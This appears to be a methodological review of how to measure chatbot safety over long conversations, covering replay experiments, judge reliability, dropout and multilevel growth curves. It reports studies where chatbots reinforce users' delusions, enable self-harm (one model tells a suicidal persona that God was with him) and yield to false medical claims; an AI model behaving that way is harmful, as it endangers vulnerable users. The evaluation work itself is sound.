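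*DailySafe* (2026) applies the same logic to a user message. In one of its 60 cases, a user plans to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. Earlier in the conversation, the user gives the vehicle's height as 2.26 metres in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The final request, the images and the chatbot's earlier replies are the same in both versions. GPT-6 Sol told the user to proceed in 17% of trials when the earlier message implied a danger and 85% when it didn't. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3% and 73%. Both models clearly used the earlier message, although Opus failed to tell the user to proceed in more than a quarter of the safe trials.

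A tester can replay a conversation without the model's earlier replies to check whether those replies are making its later answers worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed the recorded user messages from 2,973 conversations about tasks such as coding and maths, but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" before the model wrote a new final answer. The average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, with large differences between models and tasks.

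Removing replies also shortens the text, which might help by itself. Li and colleagues checked this on 264 conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacement, so length did not explain the improvement. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score.

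That 64% probably overstates the influence of individual replies. Li and colleagues compared each edited run with the original failure rather than with a fresh, unedited run, and they tried about six edits per conversation. Some failures would have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most randomness, but when the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

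In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) studied safety failures by replacing parts of the user's messages with neutral text and checking whether the model's replies became safer. Before counting an edit, they reran the unedited conversation and discarded the trial if it didn't exactly reproduce the original. This guards against chance recoveries, but it also limits the results to failures that repeat reliably. In a separate test, they deleted the text that their system had identified as responsible for the unsafe verdict, up to 15% of the user's words. This changed Llama Guard's verdict from unsafe to safe in 51% of conversations, compared with 18% when they deleted random words.

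Real logs can be replayed in the same way. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave models the user messages from real conversations, with and without the chatbot's replies. The replies in their main experiment came from the original chatbot, so it measured how another model's replies affected the model under test. They also ran a separate version with each model's own replies.

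These replays keep the user's messages fixed, so the result excludes any effect that comes from the user reacting differently. A real user who received a refusal at turn 5 might have written something else at turn 6, or left. Continuing each branch with a simulated user includes these reactions and estimates the total effect. Fixed messages suit a developer deciding whether to trim the conversation history, while a simulated user suits one who wants to know what will happen to users.

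Live branches have a further weakness, which Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Illusion of Intervention*. The prompt gives a simulated user only some traits, and the language model fills in the rest from the conversation. If one health-coaching chatbot uses technical language and another doesn't, the same "30-year-old man" may become a serious athlete with the first and an inactive person with the second. The tester is then comparing different people, although both began with the same prompt.

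Lin and colleagues detect this by asking the simulated users, after each branch, about something the chatbot could not have changed, such as race. They calculate the share of users giving each answer in each branch, add up the absolute differences between the branches, and halve the total. If 60% of users in one branch and 40% in the other say they grew up in a city, the result is 0.2. Small samples produce some difference by chance, so the benchmark is not exactly zero. Adding relevant traits to the prompt reduces the problem, but adding irrelevant ones can make it worse.

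### What the judge reads

A judge that reads only the latest reply will miss danger that depends on earlier turns. "Yes, you can double it" may be about a recipe or a dose of morphine. A judge that reads the whole conversation has this context but must read more text at every turn, and Salmani and Lewis warn that an increasingly adversarial conversation may influence its verdict. Aquilina and colleagues compromised by showing the judge up to three earlier turns. Whatever the tester chooses, the judge should not see later turns, because knowing that a conversation ended badly could make an earlier reply look worse.

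How much of the conversation the judge reads can change the conclusion. Huang and colleagues compared replies written with and without access to the chatbot's earlier messages. Their judge rated the replies written without them slightly lower in quality when it read the full conversation, but often rated the two kinds as comparable when it read only the user's messages.

Extra context doesn't always make judges more reliable. Chen's measure of emotional dependence runs from 0, where the chatbot directs the user towards other people, to 6, where it presents itself as the user's only support. Human raters agreed well on extreme examples, with a score of 0.82 where 1 is perfect agreement, but hardly at all on ordinary replies in the middle. Chen then had two judge models score 84 middling replies. Their scores differed by an average of 1.07 points when they were given the reply alone and 1.06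 when they were given the entire history. A sudden jump from one end of such a scale to the other is easy to measure, but a gradual change is harder because most of the replies fall in the middle, where scores are least reliable.

A trajectory is meaningful only if the judge would give the same reply the same score at turn 1 and turn 20. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are unsafe at every turn, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the safe ones, or 13.5% of all replies. If the longer history leads the judge to flag 15% of safe replies by turn 20, the total rises to 22.5%. The model would appear to be becoming less safe, although only the judge's error rate had changed.

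A tester can check whether the judge's scoring drifts by inserting the same reference replies at early and late turns and comparing the verdicts. Comparing experimental arms at the same turn also helps, because drift that adds the same amount to both arms' scores cancels out of the difference. It won't cancel if the judge becomes harsher towards only one kind of reply.

Human validation should cover early and late turns separately, since good overall agreement can hide poor agreement on late turns. Aquilina and colleagues came close to this by balancing their human-rated sample across the phases of distress. Most conversations in real logs are short, so a random sample would contain few late turns. Human validation matters because, in the study by Subramanian and colleagues, two human annotators both confirmed 84% of unsafe conversations in which editing the user's text had clearly reduced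 the harm, but only 42% of those whose unsafe label came from language models alone.

### How small errors add up

A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe replies changes a model's average by at most five points. But if its errors are independent, they accumulate over turns like the 5% risk per turn in world A, and the judge will wrongly flag at least one reply in 64% of flawless 20-turn conversations and 92% of flawless 50-turn ones. Keeping the 20-turn figure down to 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags only about one safe reply in 400.

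False alarms do less damage when they cluster, because they affect fewer conversations. Requiring two judges to agree also helps. If each wrongly flags 5% of safe replies and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only 0.25% of safe replies, and the share of flawless 20-turn conversations wrongly flagged falls from 64% to 5%. Real judges tend to find the same replies difficult, so the improvement will be smaller. Subramanian and colleagues did the reverse for some of their data, counting a reply as unsafe if it was flagged under either of two versions of the scoring instructions. This catches more failures, but if each version has a 5% error rate, it could wrongly flag up to 10% of safe replies and 88% of flawless 20-turn conversations.

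On a scale where nearly every reply scores 9 or 10 out of 10, as in much of the study by Keeman and Keeman, the model may weaken for several turns before its score drops. Two models that both start at the maximum may also have very different margins of safety. A more demanding scale leaves room for scores to change but is harder to apply. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every turn. Even where all five agreed, a judge model's agreement with them was 0.63 on a graded scale, compared with 0.93 on a two-way choice. The gap is partly because two options are easier to match by chance.

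### Hiding the intervention from the judge

A judge may score a conversation more favourably if the transcript shows that it received the safety measure being tested. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at ICML 2026. They wrote nine personas for simulated users prone to unsupported beliefs and ran each through three 12-turn conversations. The chatbot received periodic prompts to ground its replies in one conversation, a single safety instruction at the start of another, and neither in the third. They removed the prompts, system messages and written-out reasoning from all 27 conversations before two GPT models scored how far the chatbot had endorsed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

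Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The p-value of 0.0078 came from a test that considers all 512 ways of reversing the signs of the nine personas' differences, and it corresponds to four of them. Eight personas therefore scored lower with grounding, and the ninth showed either no difference or a small one in the opposite direction. Grounding and the single instruction did not differ detectably, but nine personas are too few to show that they work equally well.

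Liu and colleagues then tested whether the masking had worked. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the chatbot's remaining text, which of the three versions a conversation came from, and tested it each time on a persona left out of its training. It was right for 15 of the 27 conversations, compared with nine expected by chance. The judges could therefore have picked up the same clues, so the paper calls the study prompt-masked rather than blinded.

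Complete blinding may be impossible because a successful intervention changes what the chatbot writes. The judge may reward a recognisable habit, such as regularly saying "let's look at the evidence", even when the chatbot goes on to endorse the belief. Human raters looking only for endorsement could test this. The pilot also has just one score per conversation, so it can't show whether grounding helped from the start or only kept the chatbot from getting worse later.

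### Missing turns

A planned 50-turn conversation may stop at turn 12 because the user leaves, the software fails, or the text becomes too long for the model to read. Li and colleagues planned 3,135 combinations of task and model but obtained valid scores in both conditions for 2,989, and treated the rest as missing rather than as failures. Treating a score as missing is reasonable after a random network error, but a provider's content filter tends to block the most dangerous exchanges, so dropping those turns would make the model look safer than it is. Testers should therefore record why each turn is missing.

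When a conversation exceeds the model's context limit, some software silently drops or summarises the oldest messages. The model may then write its reply at turn 80 without seeing its own refusal at turn 1. Şenol avoided this by sending the intended context with every request and switching off the provider's memory and prompt rewriting.

Simulated users create the opposite problem, because they rarely leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between a sales chatbot and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a purchase. At three points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message. Real customers who didn't buy showed resistance in 25% of their messages, while their simulated versions did so in 14% and spent much more time considering the offer. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest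 reduced the average error, but mostly by making the simulated versions of eventual buyers less interested too.

Late turns with a simulated user show what would happen if everybody kept going, whereas late turns in real logs come only from the people who stayed, and the chatbot's behaviour affects who stays. Huang found that real users were slightly more likely to leave after the chatbot challenged them, so conversations in which it agreed may be overrepresented among the long ones.

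A trend can appear simply because some kinds of conversation end earlier than others. Suppose that in 40 of 100 conversations half the replies are unsafe at every turn, and in the other 60 a tenth are. The overall rate is 26%. If 20 of the riskier conversations end before turn 20, the rate among the remaining 80 is 20%, so safety appears to improve although no conversation has changed. Publishing the number of conversations still running at each turn would reveal the problem. The tester can also calculate the rate twice, counting the missing replies first as all safe and then as all unsafe. Here the range is 16% to 36%, which includes the true 26%.

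## Multilevel growth curves

A multilevel growth curve fits a line to every conversation and, at the same time, estimates what the conversations have in common. It needs the whole table of turn scores. In place of one average per model it gives an average starting level, an average change per turn, and the spread of both across conversations. The simplest version is a straight line:

y_ti = β0 + β1·t + u0i + u1i·t + e_ti

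Here y_ti is the score at turn t of conversation i, and t counts from zero, so the first reply has t = 0. Fitting a separate line to each of the invented conversations A, B and C gives these values:

| Term | Meaning for a safety team | In the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | Average starting level | 8.6 |
| β1 | Average change per turn | −0.83 |
| u0i | How far conversation i starts above or below the average | A +0.4, B −0.6, C +0.1 |
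| u1i | How far its change per turn differs from the average | A +0.63, B −0.17, C −0.46 |
| e_ti | What the conversation's own line leaves unexplained at one turn | C at turn 3: +1.9 |

Growth-curve software treats u0i and u1i as normally distributed random effects and estimates their standard deviations and correlation. The standard deviation of the slopes is often the most useful number for a safety team. Suppose scores fall by 0.05 points per turn on average, and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05. The average conversation loses about 2.5 points over 50 turns, but about 16% of conversations don't decline at all, and about 2% lose more than 7.5 points.

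The software also estimates each conversation's own line, but pulls it towards the average when the evidence for it is weak, which is called partial pooling. If scores scatter around each line with a standard deviation of one point, and the slopes vary as above, a conversation's own slope gets 4% of the weight in a six-turn conversation and 96% in a 50-turn one, with the rest going to the average slope.

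### Safe/unsafe and ordered scores

For a safe/unsafe label, the logistic version fits a straight line to the log-odds of an unsafe reply, because a line fitted to the probability itself would eventually predict values below zero or above one. The odds are the probability of an unsafe reply divided by the probability of a safe one, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.25.

log(p_ti / (1 − p_ti)) = β0 + β1·t + u0i + u1i·t

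This model has no e_ti term because it predicts a probability, which already allows for chance. A reply with a 20% risk of being unsafe can turn out either safe or unsafe. A β1 of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.105 at each turn and by 2.7 over ten turns. These multipliers are called odds ratios.

The cumulative version handles ordered scores, such as 0 for a reply that addresses a danger, 1 for one that ignores it and 2 for one that encourages it. It models the odds of scoring above each level k:

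log(P(y_ti > k) / P(y_ti ≤ k)) = β1·t + u0i + u1i·t − κ_k

The thresholds κ0 and κ1 set how common each score is at the start. With thresholds of 1 and 3, a typical first reply has a 73% chance of scoring 0, 22% of scoring 1 and 5% of scoring 2. When the line rises by one, these chances become 50%, 38% and 12%. The model uses the same slope for both thresholds, which is wrong for a chatbot that increasingly ignores danger but never encourages it.

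### Bends, phases and scenarios

Safety rarely changes at a constant rate. In Salmani and Lewis's test, GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe replies to the medical request fell from 90% at turn 1 to 46% at turn 6 and 28% at turn 51. A straight line between the first and last values falls by 1.24 points per turn and predicts 84% at turn 6. A piecewise curve with a bend at turn 6 falls by 8.8 points per turn before the bend and 0.4 after it. To fit one, the analyst replaces β1·t with β1·min(t, 5) + β2·max(t − 5, 0), where t is 0 at turn 1. The analyst must either choose the location of the bend in advance or estimate it from the data with a change-point method.

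Adding a t² term produces a smooth curve that fits a slowing decline well over the tested turns. Beyond them, the curve eventually rises and predicts a recovery that nobody has observed. Using the logarithm of the turn number instead avoids this. If the user's situation changes in stages, the analyst can drop turn number and estimate a separate level for each stage.

Scenarios need random effects too, because conversations from the same opening request resemble one another. Adding w0s + w1s·t to the regression, where s is the scenario, gives each scenario its own starting level and slope. When every scenario runs on every model, scenarios and models are "crossed", and the regression can separate the effect of a difficult scenario from that of a weak model.

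### Leaving out the spread of slopes

Analysts often keep u0i and drop u1i because the simpler regression is easier to fit. It lets conversations start at different levels but assumes they all change at the same rate. In the invented table, it gives the average slope of −0.83 a standard error of 0.17 and a p-value of about 0.0002. Treating the three slopes as a sample gives the same estimate, but with a standard error of 0.32 and a p-value of 0.13. The simpler regression makes three conversations look like proof of a decline.

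Longer conversations make the error worse. In an example with 100 conversations of 50 turns, the scatter is again one point and slopes vary by 0.05 around an average of exactly zero. The regression without random slopes gives a standard error of 0.0012, when the correct value is 0.0051. The trend would be significant in about 64% of such studies, instead of 5%. More conversations are needed to learn how much slopes vary, because extra turns only measure each conversation's slope more precisely.

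### The average curve is flatter than the individual ones

In a logistic growth curve, β1 describes the change within a conversation, and the population average changes more slowly. Suppose the log-odds of an unsafe reply start at −4 on average, with a variance of 4 between conversations, and rise by 0.1 per turn in every conversation. In a conversation that starts at −4, the risk rises from 1.8% to 50% over 40 turns. The population average rises less, from 6.8% to 50%, because some conversations already have a high risk at the start.

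On the log-odds scale, the typical conversation's curve rises by 4 and the average curve by 2.6, so the typical conversation's curve is about 1.5 times as steep. A common approximation for this ratio is √(1 + 0.346 × the intercept variance), which gives 1.54 here.

The average curve predicts the total number of unsafe replies, and the software can calculate it by averaging the predicted probabilities over the random effects. The individual curve shows how quickly one user's risk grows. Using β0 and β1 with the random effects set to zero gives the curve for a typical conversation. Reporting this curve as the population average would put the initial risk at 1.8% instead of 6.8%.

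### Distress between and within conversations

Some predictors change from turn to turn, such as how distressed the user is. Their effect on the score can differ between and within conversations, as with the fast typists who make fewer errors although hurrying makes everyone less accurate. Consider two invented conversations of three turns:

| Conversation | User's distress | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
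| D | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 6, 5 |
| E | 5, 6, 7 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each conversation, the score falls by one point for each additional point of distress. Between conversations, the more distressed user's scores are higher, by half a point per point of distress. An ordinary regression on all six turns gives a slope of +0.29, which suggests that distress makes the chatbot safer. A regression with random intercepts gives a mixture of the two slopes, −1 and +0.5, that depends on how much conversations vary.

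The remedy is to enter distress twice, once as the conversation's average and once as each turn's deviation from that average:

y_ti = β0 + βB·(average distress in i) + βW·(distress at t − average distress in i) + u0i + e_ti

βB is then 0.5 and βW is −1. Turn number needs the same treatment when conversations differ in length, because a long conversation has a higher average turn number than a short one. Otherwise, a difference between the people who stay and those who leave can look like a change over time. Even βW isn't necessarily causal, since a bad reply can cause the user's distress at the next turn.

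### Delusions and distress over 16 turns

Aquilina and colleagues used multilevel regressions in one of the more carefully designed tests of long conversations. They collected 40 published cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusions, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to recombine features of these cases into 30 user personas. Each persona had one of three delusions: that the chatbot loved them, that it was conscious, or that they had a divine mission. The conversations followed the three 16-turn distress schedules described earlier, all of which end with four turns hinting at self-harm or violence. Each delusional conversation had the same opening turns as its matched control.

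The full study has 4,200 conversations. Of these, 1,080 compare six chatbots under ordinary instructions (30 personas × 3 schedules × 2 versions × 6 chatbots), and the rest test possible remedies.

A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, rated whether each reply confirmed the delusion (0 to 2), whether it enabled harm (0 to 2) and whether it directed the user to professional or social support (yes or no). On a sample of 180 turns, its agreement with human raters was 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the humans' agreement with one another was 0.77 to 0.88. Agreement on the empathy ratings was much lower, at 0.31 to 0.55.

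Aquilina and colleagues used cumulative regressions for the two graded ratings and logistic regression for support. The predictors were the distress phase, the presence of a delusion, the interaction between them (how much the effect of a delusion depends on the phase), the schedule and the chatbot. The models included random intercepts for personas and conversations, but they had no random slopes and did not include turn number.

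When distress was mild, delusions multiplied the odds that a chatbot would direct the user to support by 1.62. In the final phase, when the danger was greatest, the interaction reduced this odds ratio to 0.63 (1.62 × 0.39), so chatbots were less likely to recommend help to a deluded user than to one without delusions. The schedule made no detectable difference.

The final four turns differed greatly between chatbots:

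| Chatbot | Directed user to support: control | Directed user to support: delusion | Harm enablement (0–2): control | Harm enablement (0–2): delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% | 0.67 | 1.29 |

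The weaker chatbots usually noticed the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues asked each one to assess the user before replying, it rated distress as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88% of the final turns with a delusion and at least 94% of those without one.

In one example, OLMo-3-7B urged a suicidal school principal to talk to someone. When the same persona described going to a bridge as obedience to God, the model replied that God was with him.

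They then tried seven changes to the instructions on the four open-weight chatbots, whose parameters anyone can download. In the control conversations, asking the chatbot to first assess distress cut the odds of enabling harm to 0.36 of their previous level. In conversations with a delusion, the interaction term multiplied this ratio by 2.69, leaving the odds at 0.97 of their previous level, almost unchanged. Asking the chatbot to identify delusions and then write itself advice on how to respond was the only change that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions in particular. This method depends on the chatbot recognising delusions, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns.

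### What random intercepts leave out

The random intercepts account for some conversations and personas being riskier throughout, but not for differences in how a delusion or rising distress changes the replies, which the table shows are large. The regression includes a separate overall level for each chatbot but a single effect of delusion for all six. The odds ratio of 0.63 for this effect averages over chatbots that became much less likely to recommend help and others that hardly changed or became more likely to. Letting the effect vary by chatbot would have described the results better, and random slopes for personas would have widened the confidence intervals.

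The main finding would probably hold. OLMo-3-7B's rate fell by 30 percentage points across 90 matched pairs. Even if only the 30 personas count as independent, and the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 50 points, the fall is more than three times the standard error of about 9 points. Llama-3.1-8B's drop of 9 points would be no larger than its standard error, so the paper's statement that this chatbot intervenes significantly less under delusion is less well supported.

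Aquilina and colleagues avoid mixing differences within conversations with differences between them. Distress follows a fixed schedule, and their regression includes that schedule, so it accounts for differences in average distress. But the last phase always comes after 12 earlier turns, so the interaction could reflect the hints of self-harm, the accumulated delusional conversation, or both.

They favour accumulation, and had GPT-5.4 label 1,200 turns for whether the chatbot accepted the user's premises. In the last phase, longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer recommendations of support in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) and slightly more in the controls (+0.26). These correlations pool all six chatbots. Weak chatbots probably have long runs and also rarely recommend help, which could produce a negative correlation even if no reply influenced the next. Separating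 accumulation from differences between chatbots requires a model with each conversation's usual level and a term for carry-over between replies, which the regressions lack. Without that term, they may also treat four similar replies in a row as four separate pieces of evidence.

The size of the interaction also depends on the judge. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the factor of 0.39 became 0.72, which is still in the same direction. Each judge is identical or closely related to one of the chatbots tested, though Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the human raters about as well as either judge did.

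Logistic regressions can fail to converge when a behaviour almost never occurs in one group, because the estimated log-odds head towards minus infinity. When Aquilina and colleagues added measures of the user's vocabulary to their regressions, two of the expanded regressions for confirmation of delusions did not converge because the behaviour was so rare in the controls.

### Medical answers under pressure

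*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models accept false medical claims, using 1.2 million trials with 500 medical questions and five open-weight models. In half the trials the false claim came with the question, and in the other half the user raised it at turn 2, after the model had answered. The turn-2 trials counted only if the model's first answer was correct. The user claimed to be a layperson, nurse, medical student or physician, and cited either no evidence, one invented study or an invented expert consensus.

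Models accepted the claim in 2.5% of one-turn trials and 7.0% of two-turn trials. Invented evidence increased acceptance in one-turn trials and reduced it in two-turn trials. The study has no growth curve, because trials had at most two turns and the regression didn't include turn number, but its crossed random intercepts for questions and models show why scenarios matter. In one-turn trials, a question one standard deviation harder than average had 67 times the odds of a false answer, compared with 3.2 times for a model one standard deviation weaker than average. Changing the questions could therefore affect the results more than changing the model.

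The study also shows in real data how averaging flattens an effect. In two-turn trials, models accepted 9.0% of claims from physicians and 5.1% from laypeople, an odds ratio of 1.9. The regression, which compares users asking the same model the same question, gives an odds ratio of 2.62, an effect about 1.5 times as large on the log scale.

Ping and colleagues also left out random slopes. In two-turn trials, their odds ratio for citing one invented study is 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65), but the invented study lowered acceptance in only four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-72B, it raised acceptance from 7.9% to 12.6%. The interval describes the average effect on these five models and these questions, and is far too narrow for predicting the effect on a sixth model.

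### What the British and American institutes recommend

The UK AI Security Institute recommends multilevel regressions for AI tests in general. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) advise testers to analyse the raw scores instead of averaging them first, and to include every level at which the data are grouped. They use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a stated range of plausible values (a prior) and updates it with the data. They advise checking afterwards that several independent runs of the software agree, and comparing alternative regressions by how well they are likely to predict new data.

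In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, mostly because there are more reasoning questions. Their regression estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two subjects.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, compared this approach with simpler ways to calculate uncertainty. Its abstract reports that methods that ignore the grouping gave biased estimates. Resampling whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times as sensitive to the amount of data.

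The three worked examples in Luettgau and colleagues' *HiBayES* have no term for turn number, so a tester would have to add one and rescale the priors. A spread of 0.1 in log-odds is small for differences between subjects, but the same spread in slopes per turn grows to 4.9 by turn 50. *HiBayES* also recommends treating two models as equivalent if the narrower of their uncertainty intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This is risky because a very small test produces a very wide interval, so equivalence is easier to declare when there is less data.

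The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave similar guidance in *New Report* (February 2026). NIST asks testers to state their statistical model and its assumptions, and to say whether a result concerns the questions in the test or the wider set of questions like them. Claims about the wider set are more uncertain because they depend on which questions the tester happened to choose. NIST tried multilevel regressions on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that they usually gave narrower intervals for these claims than simpler methods did, but required more assumptions. In a long safety test with 30 personas, the tester would similarly need to say whether a result concerns those personas or users like them.

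### Abrupt failures and hidden classes

A straight line fits conversation C badly. The scores drop only once, at turn 4, but the fitted line starts at 8.7 and falls by 1.3 points per turn. The line is 1.9 points too low just before the drop and 1.9 too high just after, and by turn 8 it predicts a score below zero. A safety team relying on the slope would look for gradual erosion instead of examining turn 4.

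The mistake is harder to see with safe/unsafe labels, because a logistic growth curve can follow the average closely even in world A, where each conversation becomes unsafe once and stays unsafe. One check is to simulate conversations from the fitted curve and count how often they switch between safe and unsafe. If the log-odds of unsafe behaviour rise by 0.3 per turn and the risk reaches 50% midway through 20 turns, a simulated conversation switches about six times, whereas a conversation in world A switches at most once.

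Growth mixture models address part of this problem by allowing several kinds of trajectory. The analyst assumes, for example, two hidden classes of conversation, each with its own average line and spread. The software estimates the lines, the share of conversations in each class, and the probability that a given conversation belongs to each. If 80% of conversations stayed level and 20% deteriorated quickly, the model would describe each group separately instead of giving one misleading average. But conversations that break suddenly at different turns still don't fit a line, and need a method that lets the turn of the break vary.

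These models often find classes that don't exist. They usually assume that slopes are normally distributed within each class, so if a single population has skewed slopes, two classes will fit it better than one. Suppose 200 conversations come from one population whose declines follow an exponential distribution, so that small declines are common and large ones are rare. Even if every slope were measured perfectly, two classes would typically score more than 50 points better than one on the BIC, a standard criterion for choosing the number of classes. Analysts usually regard a difference of 10 as strong evidence.

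Safety scores are often skewed like this, because most replies score near the top of the scale and have more room to fall than to rise. Forcing all conversations in a class to share the same line makes the problem worse, because the software then divides a continuous range of slopes into groups, which an analyst may label "stable", "declining" and "collapsing".

Unlike most psychologists, a tester can check the classes by generating new conversations and rerunning old ones. If the classes are real, conversations from new scenarios should produce the same classes in similar proportions. If each class consists almost entirely of one scenario or one model, the classes add nothing to what the tester already knew. The tester can also rerun a conversation from the deteriorating class many times from an early turn. If the reruns' rates of deterioration range continuously from none to severe, there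 is little reason to believe in two classes.

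## Why a thousand turns are not a thousand observations

A hundred conversations of 20 turns produce 2,000 scores. The usual standard error of their average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 2,000, which is correct only if the scores are independent. Turn scores depend on one another in two ways. The turns of one conversation share a scenario, a user and a set of early replies, so a conversation that starts badly tends to score low throughout. Neighbouring turns also resemble each other more than distant ones, because each reply responds to the text just before it. Each new score therefore partly repeats earlier ones, and the effective sample size is less than 2,000. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

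### Turns that share a conversation

Suppose any two turns of the same conversation have the same correlation, and turns from different conversations have none. The correlation between two turns is then the intraclass correlation (ICC). The variance of the sum of T scores from one conversation consists of T variances and T(T − 1) covariances, each ICC times the size of a variance. Dividing this total by the T variances alone gives the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of the average:

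design effect = 1 + (T − 1) × ICC

With 20 turns and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The 2,000 turns carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 2.6 times the usual one. If a tester split the conversations at random into two groups and compared them as if all 2,000 scores were independent, about 45% of such comparisons would falsely show a significant difference at the 5% threshold.

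Making conversations longer barely increases the effective sample size. With 1,000 turns in each conversation, it rises only to 333 independent turns, whereas 200 conversations of 20 turns give about 600.

The full penalty applies to overall averages and to comparisons between groups of conversations. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains that in a regression the penalty also depends on the predictor. The ICC in the formula becomes roughly the predictor's within-conversation correlation multiplied by that of the errors. A safety instruction that stays in place for a whole conversation has a correlation of 1, so the full penalty applies. The penalty nearly disappears for a probe inserted at a random turn of every conversation, because its correlation is near zero.

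### Turns that resemble their neighbours

The second kind of dependence fades with distance. If neighbouring turns have a correlation of ρ, turns two apart typically have a correlation of ρ², and so on. Adding up these correlations in both directions inflates the variance of the average by 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + …), which equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The effective sample size for the mean of a long series is therefore:

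n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

A 50-turn conversation with an autocorrelation of 0.5 provides about as much information as 17 independent turns. This estimate assumes that the level of safety is stable throughout the conversation, so it isn't valid when safety steadily declines.

Autocorrelation within conversations does not measure how much conversations differ from one another, so applying the formula to all 2,000 turns with ρ = 0.5 gives an effective sample size of 667, more than twice the 300 given by the design effect. Together, the two kinds of dependence reduce the effective sample size further. If lasting differences between conversations make up 30% of the variation, and the other 70% has an autocorrelation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 250. Analysts can use dynamic structural equation models to study carry-over as well as correct for it.

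### How many findings survive correction

In April 2026, Schessl measured how much pooled testing, which treats all turns as independent, overstates the evidence. The data were 202 conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, containing 11,639 "turn pairs" (each is one turn). Claude Opus 4.6 labelled every turn for three properties, including whether the reply was manipulative. Schessl also calculated 66 measures of each turn. Their average autocorrelation ranged from 0.06, for how far the meaning of the text had moved since the previous turn, to 0.93, for running totals.

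Pooled testing, adjusted for the number of tests, found 81 significant associations between a measure and a label. Schessl then applied two separate corrections, one that shrank the sample size with the formula above and one that resampled whole conversations 2,000 times. Forty-seven associations kept a p-value below 0.05 under both corrections, and the other 34 (42%) were lost.

Schessl had also held out 50 conversations. Of the 44 associations in the other 152 conversations that survived correction, 25 (57%) recurred in the held-out sample, compared with 9 of the 30 (30%) that were significant only under pooled testing. This gap supports the correction less than it appears to, because strong associations are more likely both to survive correction and to recur. A stricter p-value threshold without the correction would probably have produced a similar gap.

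Schessl surveyed about 30 papers from 2020 to 2025 that report turn-level statistics and found that 26 made no correction. Some of these mainly introduce datasets such as WildChat, so the survey shows that correction is rare but doesn't measure how many published findings are wrong.

### Testing the correction

Schessl's formula is the one for the mean of a single series, but the 81 associations are correlations between two series, a measure and a label. Chance correlations become more common only when both series drift, because a long run of high scores can then happen to coincide with a long run of one label. The standard formula therefore uses the product of the two autocorrelations. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace it to a 1935 paper by Bartlett:

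n_eff = n(1 − ρxρy)/(1 + ρxρy)

Schessl took the single-series formula from oceanography, but oceanographers also use the product of the two series' autocorrelations for correlations. *Subpolar North Atlantic western boundary density anomalies and the Meridional Overturning Circulation* applies the same t-test as Schessl, with that product in place of the single autocorrelation.

The two formulas give very different results in Schessl's worked example, a correlation of 0.15 over 200 turns with a measure whose autocorrelation is 0.8. The single-series formula reduces the 200 turns to 22 effective observations and raises the p-value from 0.034 to 0.51. If the label has an autocorrelation of 0.5, the product formula gives 86 effective observations, almost four times as many, and a p-value of about 0.17. The correlation is not significant under either formula. The formulas agree only when the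 label's autocorrelation is 1, which means the label practically never changes during a conversation.

An appendix to Schessl's paper estimates that if labels were assigned to turns at random, pooled testing of a running total would give false positives about 70% of the time. The correct figure is 5%, because random labels have no autocorrelation. The product of the labels' autocorrelation and the measure's is therefore zero, however smooth the measure is, and the sample size needs no correction.

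Afyouni and colleagues showed this with brain scans. They correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain, so any association must be due to chance. Forty of the correlations were significant before correcting for autocorrelation, and three were afterwards. Correction hardly changed the first region's correlation with a region that had almost no autocorrelation, even though the first region was strongly autocorrelated.

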